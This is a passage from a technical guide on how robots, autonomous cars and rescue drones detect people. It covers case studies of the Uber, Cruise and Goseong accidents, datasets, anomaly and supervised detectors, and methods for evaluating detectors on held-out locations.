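To work out where an object is heading, software needs its position at two or more different times. Uber's program discarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed, so after every change but the last it predicted that she would stand still. When a label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the program combined that history with a typical goal for the label. It expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane, so under those labels it predicted that she would too. At the last change, 1.2 seconds before impact, it labelled her a bicycle and assigned a goal without any history, and by then she was in the car's lane. A steady pedestrian label might have produced a crossing path, although Uber had not designed the system to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The discarded positions would have shown that she was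 crossing, since a person walking at an ordinary 1.3 metres per second moves almost 6 metres sideways in the 4.4 seconds between the first and last rows of the table.

The lost seconds mattered because Uber had limited how hard the software could brake. Uber allowed a deceleration of at most 7 metres per second squared, increasing by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. From 44.6 miles per hour, a stop within those limits takes about 42 metres. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the label first changed to bicycle, and about 22 metres away when the software detected an emergency.

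The software then held off braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. The company feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, and it relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in. After that second the software could no longer avoid the crash within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

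The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone for five of the six seconds before the crash. Uber's software also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever it was driving. Volvo, the manufacturer, later simulated its own system on 20 variations of the pedestrian's path. The system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the rest. These results are a best case, because the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

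Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when that would only soften a collision. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber's engineers already knew the scene when the company made this estimate.

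### San Francisco, 2023: losing track of a person under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi's operator, Cruise, hired a law firm to investigate the company's response to the crash and an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed the combined report with a state regulator. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the report's timelines and drew safety lessons from them.

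The taxi had tracked the woman for more than half a minute and correctly labelled her a pedestrian. At 4.8 seconds before it hit her, the taxi had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with the two colliding. But its planning software only checked whether either path would cross the taxi's, and the taxi kept accelerating.

After the Nissan struck her, the taxi's software identified her as a pedestrian only intermittently, and last did so 0.3 seconds before the taxi reached her. The taxi still braked, because its sensors detected occupied space ahead and the software treated it as a possible person. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

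About a twentieth of a second later, the taxi drove off again. The software had an inaccurate position for the woman at the moment of impact and wrongly classified the collision as a hit to the taxi's side. Cruise had programmed the taxi to pull over in the outermost lane after that kind of collision instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error the software did not recognise the spot as a stopping place. The taxi dragged the woman about 6 metres, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither labelled nor tracked them.

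Exponent concluded that the changing label did not cause the second movement, because after a collision the software treated everything except vehicles as a person. The software categorized the person correctly but got their position wrong, and that error led to the dragging. A buyer who asks only how often a robot labels people correctly would miss this kind of fault.

The taxi stopped because the woman's body resisted its motion and made a wheel slip. The software registered this as a fault in the vehicle 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the taxi came to rest three seconds later. Without that fault, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres. Koopman argues that if a car has probably just hit a pedestrian and then lost track of them, it should not move until a remote operator has checked. Exponent also found that an attentive human driver would have stayed put.

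It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, which Koopman counts as a missed opportunity. But she landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had to react instantly. Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues more convincingly that the taxi could have slowed earlier, when a pedestrian was standing in the path of a car beside it.

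### Goseong, 2023: a worker and a machine for boxes

On 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man in his 40s at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a robotics company and was inspecting the sensors of a machine that stacked boxes of peppers on pallets. Forkliftaction's *South Korean robot kills worker, report* says sensor problems had delayed a test run by two days, and the robot pushed him against the conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest.

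Headlines around the world said that an industrial robot had killed a South Korean worker after mistaking him for a box. That account came from the Yonhap news agency, which The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) cites as saying that the machine "apparently" failed to tell him from the boxes. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death*, a police investigator said that the machine simply picked up boxes and put them on pallets, and was not an advanced robot with artificial intelligence.

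A machine of that kind may have no label for people. If its sensor registers only that something is at the pick-up point, a man standing there triggers the same movement as a box. The machine may not have a trained detector that could be improved to prevent this.

The police had not settled the cause when these reports appeared. According to the Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, early evidence pointed more to human error than to a fault in the machine, but officers were still examining whether the robot was defective or badly designed. The public evidence therefore shows that the robot gripped and crushed the worker during an inspection, but not that an image-recognition program misidentified him.

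### Glare and fog on the road

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving can fail without warning in poor visibility, much as a search detector can in the dark. This driver-assistance software relies on cameras and requires a driver to supervise it. Tesla's cars are supposed to detect when poor visibility has degraded the system and warn the driver. In the notice opening the current stage of its investigation, NHTSA (2026) describes the suspected defect as a failure to do either.

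NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that four crashes prompted the evaluation, and that the conditions involved include sun glare and fog. In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that typically precedes a recall, covering about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla has developed an update, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

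The case was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), for more data on whether the system alerts drivers in time. An open investigation does not establish that the system is defective. Nine crashes are also weak evidence of how often the failure occurs without the number of miles driven in glare and fog, and Electrek reports that the regulator suspects Tesla of under-reporting. The case still matters to anyone buying a camera-based robot, because the regulator is treating the missing warning as a possible defect in its own right.

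### Robot arms in a rearranged kitchen

Many new household and factory robots use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and directly output the movements of an arm. The best ones succeed almost every time on LIBERO, a common set of simulated household tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one thing about the scene changes.

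Fei and colleagues moved the main camera, started the arm in a different pose, changed the light, altered textures, added image noise, reworded the instruction or rearranged the objects. The public test set has 10,030 such variants. According to *DIVA* (2026), the test set's standard protocol allows a model to train only on the unchanged tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the ten models that Fei and colleagues tested.

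| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Light changed | Objects rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT score two points apart in the familiar scene but 55 points apart once the camera moves. A second camera on the robot's wrist explains part of the gap, because its close-up view stays much the same when the main camera moves. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of attempts.

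The researchers then separated the rearranged scenes with added distracting objects from those in which the target object had moved. The distracting objects made little difference to half of the models, but moving the target sharply reduced success. When the researchers told the robot to fetch the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm still tended to reach for the soup. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned where the target usually stands instead of what it looks like. In a real kitchen, a hot pan or someone's hand could be in that place.

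Newer models do considerably better overall. *ΔWAM* (2026), published in October, reports success rates of 98.2 per cent on the unchanged tasks and 87.8 per cent across all the variants, which means its model fails almost seven times as often on the variants. On rearranged objects it succeeds only 58.4 per cent of the time. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reaches 82.1 per cent on rearranged objects and 98.3 per cent under changed light, but only 66.0 per cent when the arm starts in a different pose, compared with 96.2 per cent for ΔWAM. A buyer therefore needs the score for each condition, as with the detectors tested in smoke and firelight.

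All of these tests took place in simulation and measured completed tasks, not injuries. In a failed attempt, the arm may simply have missed the object. The results show how easily such a robot can misjudge a scene, but they cannot be used to estimate an accident rate.

### Safeguards that work without a label

Factories have long protected people from machines that cannot recognise them. The simplest method is a fence with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate. Where a fence would be in the way, a row of light beams called a light curtain stops the machine when anything breaks a beam. A laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive mat also stops the machine when it detects something in the area. None of these methods has to distinguish a person from a trolley, since nothing should be in that space while the machine is running.

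A presence sensor must be far enough away for the machine to stop in time:

minimum distance = walking speed × stopping time

If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to stop, the curtain has to be at least 0.8 metres from the arm's reach. People who lean in with an outstretched hand need an extra margin.

Robots that share a space with people can also limit their speed and force. The energy of a moving arm is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 10-kilogram arm carries 5 joules at 1 metre per second and 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. An arm can also stop when its motors meet more resistance than expected. The slipping wheel in San Francisco worked somewhat like this, but only by accident and several seconds too late. Low speed protects people less when the arm holds a knife or pins someone to a wall, because a small force on a small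 area can still do harm.

Physical safeguards fail when people switch them off. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Company owner jailed and firm fined £700,000 after death of employee* describes the death of Andrew Tibbott, whom a robotic packing arm crushed in West Yorkshire in 2017. The line came with safety fencing and an automatic power cut-off, but someone deliberately disabled or bypassed them within weeks of its installation. Like the worker in Goseong, Tibbott was attending to a sensor when he died. Cleaning and repairs bring people inside the fence, so they also need a way to lock off the machine's power while they work. In Queensland, a court sentenced a food packaging company in July 2026 after a robotic arm reactivated and broke three of a worker's ribs, according to the Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor.

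Cars can do something similar by braking for any solid object in their path, as the Cruise taxi did when it no longer classified the person as a pedestrian. But a needless stop is more dangerous on a road than in a factory. A car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag can be hit from behind, and fear of such false alarms led Uber to delay braking in Tempe.

### Why a search cannot do without the label

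A presence sensor works in a factory because the protected space is normally empty. On the example hillside with one hiker among 10,000 rocks and bushes, a system that reported every object would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.0001. At ten seconds per report, a reviewer would need almost 28 hours to check them all, no better than searching the images without a detector.

A factory robot makes the situation safer by stopping for an unknown object, but a rescue drone that hovers over one still has to find out whether it is a person.

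In some searches, conditions are closer to those in a factory. Concrete slabs in a quiet pile of rubble don't make small, regular movements like breathing, so radar can treat any such movement as a possible survivor without recognising a human shape. Speed and force limits are also useful on a ground robot that crawls through debris, because it may touch a person's dust-covered arm that its detector has misclassified as concrete.

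## Assembling training data and choosing a detector

Few photographs of real casualties are public, so most of the collections used to train rescue detectors show volunteers who act the part.

### The collections and the people in them

Manzini and Murphy counted at least 19 detection models trained on the HERIDAL, SARD and WiSARD image collections. HERIDAL comes from mountain search exercises. *Search and Rescue Image Dataset for Person Detection*, by Sambolek and Ivasic-Kos, describes SARD, in which actors play exhausted and injured people or just walk, sit and lie in the countryside. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that HERIDAL and SARD contain only calm, clear, well-lit scenes. *WiSARD*, by Broyles, Hayner and Leung (2022), added night, snow and thermal images.

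*High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* (Büttner, Führer et al., 2026) introduces AIResQ, which shows volunteers posing as injured in the mountains, and a separate benchmark of images from real operations and exercises. *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* (Nathan, Gessner et al., 2026) provides photographs from a police search near the German village of Weitefeld.

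| Collection | Images and sensor | Height | Terrain | Who appears | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERIDAL | About 500 to 1,600 colour photographs, depending on the release | High | Mountains | Exercise participants | People |
| SARD | Colour video frames, 862 of them in the AegisBench test | Low | Varied countryside | Actors | People |
| WiSARD | 55,942, colour and thermal | 20–120 m | Forest, fields, rock, coast, snow | Volunteers aged 11 to 70, mostly students | People |
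| NOMAD | 42,825 colour frames | Up to 90 m | Forest park, quarry, farms, lake | 100 adult actors | People, with the share of the body visible |
| AIResQ | 9,788 thermal | 50–120 m | Mountains | Volunteers aged 6 to 50, and passers-by | People |
| AIResQ Benchmark | 1,988 thermal | Not stated | Wilderness | People in real operations and exercises | People |
| Weitefeld | 10,659 colour photographs | About 300 m | Dense forest | Nobody posed | People, shelters, objects, unknown |

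Only the Weitefeld collection labels anything besides people. A team that wants a detector for helmets or rucksacks will have to label its own examples. Searches over water also need different images, such as those in SeaDronesSee, which *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* describes as a collection for finding swimmers from drones.

The number of images is a poor measure of their variety. Broyles and colleagues filmed at 30 frames per second and kept every sixth frame, so the 55,942 images in WiSARD amount to about three hours of video. The paper's text lists 33,786 colour and 22,156 thermal images, but its tables add up to 22,156 colour and 32,329 thermal, so anyone who needs an exact number of either would have to count the files.

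### How staged images differ from missing people

Manzini and Murphy list four ways these collections misrepresent a real search. The people in them wear bright, clean clothes, whereas a missing person is often covered in mud. They often hold drone controllers. Many stand in the open or on a trail, although lost people tend to seek shelter and move to lower ground. The collections also leave out clues such as backpacks or count them as errors.

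*Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* reports a small field test that suggests clothing can greatly affect detection. The researchers filmed a still person from several heights and checked whether a detector's 16 highest-scoring marks included that person. When the person wore earth-coloured clothes, a detector trained on HERIDAL met this criterion in at most 7.5 per cent of frames from 60 metres and above. With a bright vest, the best settings reached 95 per cent at 60 metres and 100 per cent at 90. The exact percentages are unreliable because the test involved one person at one site, and some groups had only five frames.

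The controllers probably appear in the images because the pilots photograph themselves. In the test flights described in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025), two operators stood at the take-off point and appeared in the first and last images of every flight. A network trained on many such images may become biased toward upright people with bent arms, so a team should remove most of these images from the training data.

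The criticism about open ground applies less to WiSARD, where about 41,000 images are tagged "off trail", although a person off a trail can still be easy to see.

A team can correct how clues are treated by labelling them as a separate class. If it lacks the time, it can mark them as areas to ignore, so that training neither rewards nor penalises a box predicted there.

To test how much the choice of training collection matters, Büttner and colleagues trained five kinds of detector on several thermal collections and ran them all on the AIResQ Benchmark, which they had kept out of training. Detectors trained on AIResQ reached the best average precision, 0.55, compared with 0.31 for the best result from any other collection. However, two of the five detectors did slightly better after training on other collections.

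The size of the people may explain part of this gap. The average person in the benchmark is about 10 pixels tall in an image 512 pixels high, while the average person in WiSARD would be about 35 pixels tall at the same image height.

When people are this small, the benchmark may also reject useful boxes, as the lidar test could for people lying down. For a person 8 pixels wide and 10 tall, a box of the right size placed 2 pixels too far right and 2 too low has an intersection over union of only 43 per cent with the true box, below the usual minimum of 50.

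### Collecting the missing examples

A team can start by listing the conditions of its past searches and counting how many training images it has for each. WiSARD's tables list 35,695 images by day and 7,141 by night, and only 1,145 of the night images are in colour. Five kinds of terrain, four times of day and four postures make 80 combinations, more than a volunteer team can film well, so it should begin with those that occur most often in its callouts. A network will usually learn more from ten seconds of video at each of 20 places than from a long flight over one place.

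Volunteers should lie still under bushes, behind rocks and in ditches, with their limbs bent and their clothes muddy. For *UAV multispectral multi-domain feature optimization*, researchers dressed volunteers posing as injured people in camouflage of different colours and placed them at random in desert, woodland and urban scenes. Someone on the ground should record each person's position during filming, because a well-hidden volunteer is also hard to find in the images. The labels should include how much of the body is visible, as they do in NOMAD, so that the team can measure recall for hidden people separately.

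If the team uses averaged thermal images, it may not need to film in the woods. Schedl and colleagues found that averaging removed most of the effect of the leaves, so they could record training images in open fields. This does not work for ordinary single photographs, in which the leaves still cover the person. The *RGB and Thermal Integral Image dataset for Search and Rescue* (2022) offers averaged colour and thermal images from 18 flights at six sites.

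### Keeping the empty scenes

Most photographs from a search show no people, and the same was true of the wilderness test flights. A network needs these empty images to learn what bare rock and fallen branches look like, but developers often discard them because they contain nothing to label.

Broyles and colleagues cut their colour images into 512-pixel tiles and kept only 0.1 per cent of the tiles without a person, in both the training and test sets. Their detector reached a precision of 0.944 and a recall of 0.845. Removing empty tiles from a test set can raise the measured precision, because it leaves fewer chances for false alarms. For example, 1,000 frames of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, with one person in each, would make 40 tiles per frame and 39,000 empty tiles in total. A detector that wrongly marks one empty tile in 200 would raise 195 false alarms on the full set, but probably none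 on the 39 empty tiles left after the same cull.

AIResQ includes more scenes without people, which make up 28.5 per cent of its images. A team can add more from its own flights, especially frames in which an earlier version of the detector wrongly marked a rock or a stump as a person. WiSARD also includes a dog and a cat to reduce false alarms on animals, but Broyles and colleagues could not safely film wild animals.

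### Synthetic images

Synthetic images can supply scenes that are too dangerous or too rare to film. The simplest method alters a real photograph, for example by darkening it or adding haze. Another pastes a cut-out person onto an empty landscape. A third renders the whole scene from three-dimensional models. This lets the developer choose the posture, light and camera height, and it produces the bounding boxes automatically.

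If every person pasted into the training images has a slightly sharp edge or lacks a shadow, the network may learn to detect those flaws instead of people. Developers can counter this by pasting in rocks and bushes the same way, so that the flaws no longer predict a person. They must also match each pasted person's size to the flying height, and the person's blur and noise to the surrounding ground.

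Little direct evidence shows how well detectors trained on rendered casualties perform in real search footage. The closest tests used altered photographs. In the HazyDet tests, training on simulated haze and then on real fog photographs clearly improved detection in real fog, although the targets were vehicles and the real photographs may account for much of the gain. But retraining on darkened photographs hardly improved the detection of people in real night images. Synthetic images are therefore worth trying alongside real ones, but only a test on real footage can show whether they helped.

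### Supervised networks

A supervised network trained on hand-drawn boxes can recognise a person in dull clothes by their shape and ignore a bright yellow flower. Its weakness is that it depends on its training examples.

The best choice of training data also depends on the height of the camera. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* compares versions of YOLO11n, a small standard detector, on video of a person in red walking on pale gravel. A version trained on HERIDAL and run on full-resolution tiles included the walker among its top 16 detections in 92 per cent of frames from 117 metres, but only 4 per cent from 9 metres. A version trained only on everyday photographs did so in 88 per cent of frames from 9 metres, but no more than 18 per cent from 60 metres and above. A team that flies at different heights may need more than one set of weights.

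### Colour anomalies and the RX rule

A colour-anomaly detector flags pixels whose colour is unusual for the image, so it needs no pictures of people. The most common method in this field is RX, named after Irving Reed and Xiaoli Yu. For each pixel it calculates

*d* = (*x* − *m*)′ *S*<sup>−1</sup> (*x* − *m*)

Here *x* is a column of the pixel's red, green and blue values, and *m* is the average of those columns over the image. *S* is the covariance matrix, a three-by-three table of how much each colour varies and how the colours vary together. The prime turns the column into a row, so the result is a single number. A larger *d* means a more unusual colour.

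If the three colours varied independently, you could calculate *d* by dividing the pixel's difference from the average in each colour by that colour's standard deviation, then adding the squares of the three results. Suppose a meadow averages 90 red, 110 green and 60 blue, with standard deviations of 20, 20 and 15. A red jacket at 200, 40 and 50 gets 5.5² + 3.5² + 0.67², or about 43. A muddy coat at 110, 100 and 60 gets 1² + 0.5² + 0², or 1.25, so it ranks as less unusual than most of the grass.

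In real photographs the colours rise and fall together, because sunlit ground is brighter in all three. RX accounts for this through *S*. With two colours and a correlation of 0.9, a pixel one standard deviation brighter in both gets a *d* of about 1, while a pixel one standard deviation brighter in one and darker in the other gets 20. RX therefore responds much more strongly to changes in hue than to patches of sun and shade.

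The operator sets the cut-off by choosing how often an ordinary background pixel may exceed it by chance. If the background follows a normal distribution, a rate of 0.001 corresponds to a *d* of about 16.3, which the red jacket easily exceeds. However, a 12-megapixel photograph of nothing but grass will have 12,000,000 × 0.001 = 12,000 flagged pixels. A person would then have to check almost every image, which the detector is meant to avoid.

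Clustering removes many of these chance pixels because they tend to be scattered, while flagged pixels on a jacket lie side by side. In the images from the Wu-Murad search, Manzini and Murphy grouped neighbouring flagged pixels and discarded groups smaller than 209 pixels. They also discarded any image with no groups or more than four. That left 5,234 of the 18,759 images, none of which the reviewers passed to the search teams.

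The filter can also remove what the team is looking for. From 100 metres, the example person fits in a rectangle of 42 by 12 pixels. A jacket that fills half of it covers about 250 pixels, so the filter keeps it. From 200 metres, the same jacket covers about 63 pixels and the filter removes it, as it would a 36-pixel helmet seen from 100 metres. The team should therefore base the minimum size on the ground sampling distance and the smallest object it wants to find. The filter would also discard an image of a person among five flowering bushes, because the image has too many groups.

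RX works better on averaged images. *Evaluation of Color Anomaly Detection in Multispectral Images For Synthetic Aperture Sensing* (2022) explains that combining views reduces background variation. Halving the standard deviations quadruples *d* for the same difference in colour. Anomaly detection can use temperature instead of colour, as Amala Arokia Nathan and colleagues did with their six drones.

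### Searching by description

To make an open-vocabulary detector respond to a phrase such as "red helmet", developers train one network to turn image regions into lists of numbers and another to do the same for text, using many pictures with captions. Training pushes matching lists to point in the same direction. To search a new image, the software compares the list *a* for each region with the list *b* for the phrase:

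similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The similarity is 1 if the two lists point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector reports regions whose similarity is high enough.

*Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking* (2025) reports that detectors that match objects to a phrase overemphasise single nouns and neglect words that express relations. Given the phrase "person under a fallen tree", a detector may therefore draw boxes around any person or any tree. The operator has to choose the wording carefully for each object.

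Researchers have only begun to test open-vocabulary detectors on rescue images. *Open-Vocabulary vs Supervised Learning Methods for Post-Disaster Visual Scene Understanding* (2026) covers three such models, OWL-ViT, Grounding DINO and YOLOE. Its datasets show floods, earthquake damage and wildfires, and include LADD, a rescue collection of 1,365 images. LADD has only one labelled class, so it can't be used to test whether the phrase "red helmet" finds a helmet. The paper also describes a version of YOLOE that needs no phrase but chooses from a fixed list of 4,585 names, so it helps buyers to know which version a product uses.

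These models are likely to do poorly on small objects because they learn mostly from everyday pictures. The version of YOLO11n that did poorly from 60 metres up also learned mostly from such pictures. Before a search, the team can put a similar rucksack on similar ground, photograph it from the planned height and try several phrases. If the detector misses the rucksack with every phrase, the team should not expect it to find the real one.

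### The Weitefeld search

Nathan and colleagues published photographs that show how these methods perform in a real forest. In April 2025, police were looking for a murder suspect who had probably fled into 60 square kilometres of woodland. After three weeks they believed he was dead. A research aircraft photographed part of the area at 3 to 5 centimetres per pixel. Over five days, 160 volunteers looked through 10,659 of the images and reported 405 findings, including barrels, tarpaulins and possible shelters. Police checked the 238 that seemed relevant and did not find the suspect.

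The researchers then tested six anomaly detectors on the findings. Three were neural networks that the researchers had not adapted to forests. These detected fewer than 30 per cent of the findings, with a precision below 3.5 per cent. The other three, including two versions of RX, relied on colour statistics and detected nearly all the findings, but with a precision below 0.75 per cent.

These figures are based on pixels, so they do not give the number of false alarms a reviewer would have to dismiss. The near-perfect detection rate is also less impressive than it looks, because a single flagged pixel inside a finding's box counted as a detection. The box around one home-made shelter measures 74 by 68 pixels, or 5,032 pixels. Software that flagged pixels at random at a rate of 0.001 would have a 99 per cent chance of hitting that box at least once. The volunteers had also used RX maps as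 an aid, so they may have been more likely to report objects that RX had flagged.

Nathan and colleagues also trained YOLOv12, a recent supervised detector, on the labelled findings. Its confidence averaged 0.016 per cent and never exceeded 2.6 per cent, so any usual threshold would have rejected every detection. They attribute the failure to vegetation, which often left only a few pixels of an object visible. The training data may also have contributed, because the 34,424 labels show the same 405 findings about 85 times each, and a class such as "object" covers things that look nothing alike. The test therefore does not show that a detector trained on thousands of different people would fail as badly.

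The volunteers could use context that the software lacked. A tree stump looks odd in one picture, but a person who has seen 50 stumps stops reporting them. But neither people nor software could have found the suspect in these images. He had died inside an underground concrete pipe. Heavy rain later washed his body out, and it turned up in August in an open field, about 200 metres from where the flight plan had ended.

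### Choosing for a particular search

The team should choose a detector based on what it knows about the missing person. Manzini and Murphy suggest that future models could take the person's age and clothing colour as inputs, along with the flying height. Until then, the operator has to match the method to the case. The suggestions below are based on how the methods work and on the tests above, but nobody has compared all the methods on one set of searches.

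| What the team knows | Start with | Check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Bright clothes, ground of an even colour | RX with clustering | Whether flowers, signs or autumn leaves have the same colour |
| Dull or unknown clothes, open ground | Supervised detector trained at the same height and camera angle | Whether it finds a still volunteer in similar clothes |
| A distinctive object, such as a yellow tent | Open-vocabulary detector and RX | Whether the phrase finds a similar object from the planned height |
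| Person probably alive under dense trees | Averaged thermal images | Whether the ground is cool enough |
| Person probably buried in mud or wreckage | Human review of every image, with a detector only to set the order | Whether there are enough reviewers |

Running RX and a supervised detector together can help because they fail in different ways. RX may flag a bright rucksack that the network has no label for, and the network may recognise a walker in brown whom RX misses. Both are likely to miss a muddy person curled up under a bush.

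If the team needs results during the flight, the available computer limits which detectors it can use. RX needs only a few multiplications per pixel. At Weitefeld, eight fast computers processed all 10,659 images in about half an hour, or roughly 1.4 seconds per 51-megapixel image on each machine. Open-vocabulary models are usually much larger than YOLO11n, so they are more practical to run on a computer at the base.

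Even a small supervised detector can be too slow when people appear small in the frame, because finding them takes more computation. With the walker at 117 metres, one pass of YOLO11n over the shrunken video frame had the person among its top 16 detections in only 2 per cent of frames. Four times the computation raised this to 89 per cent, and 24 times raised it only to 92 per cent. The researchers did not time the detector on a drone's computer.

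A drone can also share the work with a computer on the ground. In another test in the same paper, on HERIDAL images from places outside the training set, YOLO11n selected 16 small crops per photograph and a larger network rescored them. Recall rose from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent. At two photographs per second, sending the crops requires a radio link of about 2.5 megabits per second. The person was in one of the 16 crops 71 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for all of YOLO11n's marks. The ground computer receives only the crops, so it cannot detect anyone outside them.

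## Measuring a detector before it is used

A team that has chosen a detector still has to measure how many people it misses, and how often it mistakes rocks and stumps for people, in places its developers never photographed. Published scores seldom show this, because many come from test images taken in the same places as the training images.

### The steps in order

A developer who makes a choice after seeing the test results can easily make it in the detector's favour, so it matters which comes first.

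1. Name the operating conditions, such as an open hillside by day from 100 metres or a forest edge at dusk from 60. The team's past callouts will suggest most of them. Each condition should also specify the person's posture and clothing, and how much of the body is visible.
2. Sort the images by location and divide the locations into three groups. The network learns from the training images. The developer uses the validation images to choose settings, and nobody runs the detector on the test images until the end. No location may appear in more than one group.
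3. Decide how many false alarms per frame the reviewers can handle, then choose the lowest confidence threshold that stays within that number on the validation images.
4. Freeze the threshold, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani did for AegisBench, since a search team cannot retune it on the day.
5. Run the detector on the held-out locations. Report recall and false alarms for each condition, with an interval that reflects how much the results vary from place to place.

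Most of the evidence on what goes wrong when developers skip a step comes from *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, a November 2026 paper by Raghu Venkat and Tricha Anjali. Both work for Numberz.ai, which paid for the study and built one of the detectors tested. In their results, a standard detector, YOLO11n, still did much better than the company's. They wrote down their main tests before running them and marked later comparisons as exploratory.

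### Holding out whole locations

Drone frames taken a second apart are nearly identical. If a developer assigns frames to training and test sets at random, most test frames will have a close copy in the training set. The detector can then score well because it was trained on images of the same person in the same place.

Venkat and Anjali measured the effect of training and testing a detector on frames from the same recordings. They used HIT-UAV, a public collection of 2,898 thermal drone images with 12,312 labelled people. They inferred from the frame numbers that the images came from 39 recording blocks, each filmed at one height and in one kind of light. All 39 blocks had frames in both the published training and test sets. They tested their own small detector on the published split, then divided the blocks into five groups and trained it five more times, each time leaving out one group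 and testing on it.

| Test images | Recall | False alarms per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Published split, with blocks in both sets | 32.7% | 0.11 |
| Whole blocks held out | 12.3% | 0.18 |

In both cases, the threshold was set to give 0.1 false alarms per frame on validation images. With whole blocks held out, the detector found little more than a third as many people as in the other case but raised more false alarms.

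This comparison is exploratory. Venkat and Anjali had chosen one of the detector's settings using frames from blocks that later served as test blocks. When they repeated the held-out test without that flaw, recall was 10.4 per cent, so the flaw does not explain the drop. The two splits also differed in other ways, so shared recordings may not account for the whole drop. Venkat and Anjali had no flight logs to confirm that the blocks showed different sites. If two blocks show the same site, recall at a new site could be even lower.

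The drop may be larger or smaller for other detectors. This one has only 46,000 parameters, compared with 2.6 million in YOLO11n. On the held-out blocks, YOLO11n found 54.5 per cent of the people, with 0.14 false alarms per frame. Venkat and Anjali did not report its results on the published split, so the size of its drop can't be worked out from their paper.

Some test sets contain exact copies of training images, which can inflate a detector's measured recall. In the release of HERIDAL that Venkat and Anjali used, a modified version on the public archive Zenodo, 66 of the 103 test images were byte-for-byte copies of training images. Two locations that seemed to appear only in the test set were also in the training set under another code. Venkat and Anjali make no claim about other releases. Suppose each image shows one person, and a detector finds everyone in the 66 copied images but only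 half the people in the other 37. Its recall would be 82 per cent on the full test set but only 50 per cent on new images.

Software can easily find exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the bytes of each file. A resized or recompressed copy has a different hash, but a developer can find it by shrinking every image to a thumbnail and comparing the pixels. Coordinates and recording times help to find places that appear under two names. Removing the HERIDAL copies changed Venkat and Anjali's own results by less than one percentage point, because they had already held out whole locations.

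The same people can also appear in both the training and test sets. A network trained on images of a volunteer in an orange coat may detect that coat at a new site more easily than a stranger's, so the test set should have new volunteers as well as new sites.

### What happens to the threshold on new ground

For the mountain images, Venkat and Anjali kept 1,582 photographs of 3,091 people at 15 locations. They trained YOLO11n three times, each time choosing the threshold at one location and testing at others, until they had tested at all 15. They did this in two runs, with two targets for false alarms per frame.

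| Run | Target false alarms per frame | Actual false alarms per frame | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.5 | 1.70 | 52.6% |
| Earlier | 1.0 | 3.08 | 59.0% |
| Later | 0.5 | 0.87 | 45.1% |
| Later | 1.0 | 1.68 | 53.1% |

The detector exceeded its false-alarm target by 1.7 to 3.4 times, probably because some validation locations have few rocks shaped like people. A developer can set a low threshold at such a location without causing many false alarms, but the same threshold causes far more at a rockier one. Choosing the threshold using several validation locations would make it depend less on any one of them.

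The example drone takes about 250 photographs in a 20-minute flight at 100 metres. If there is one false alarm per photograph and each takes ten seconds to dismiss, a reviewer would need 42 minutes to dismiss them all. At 3.08 false alarms per photograph, the reviewer would need more than two hours.

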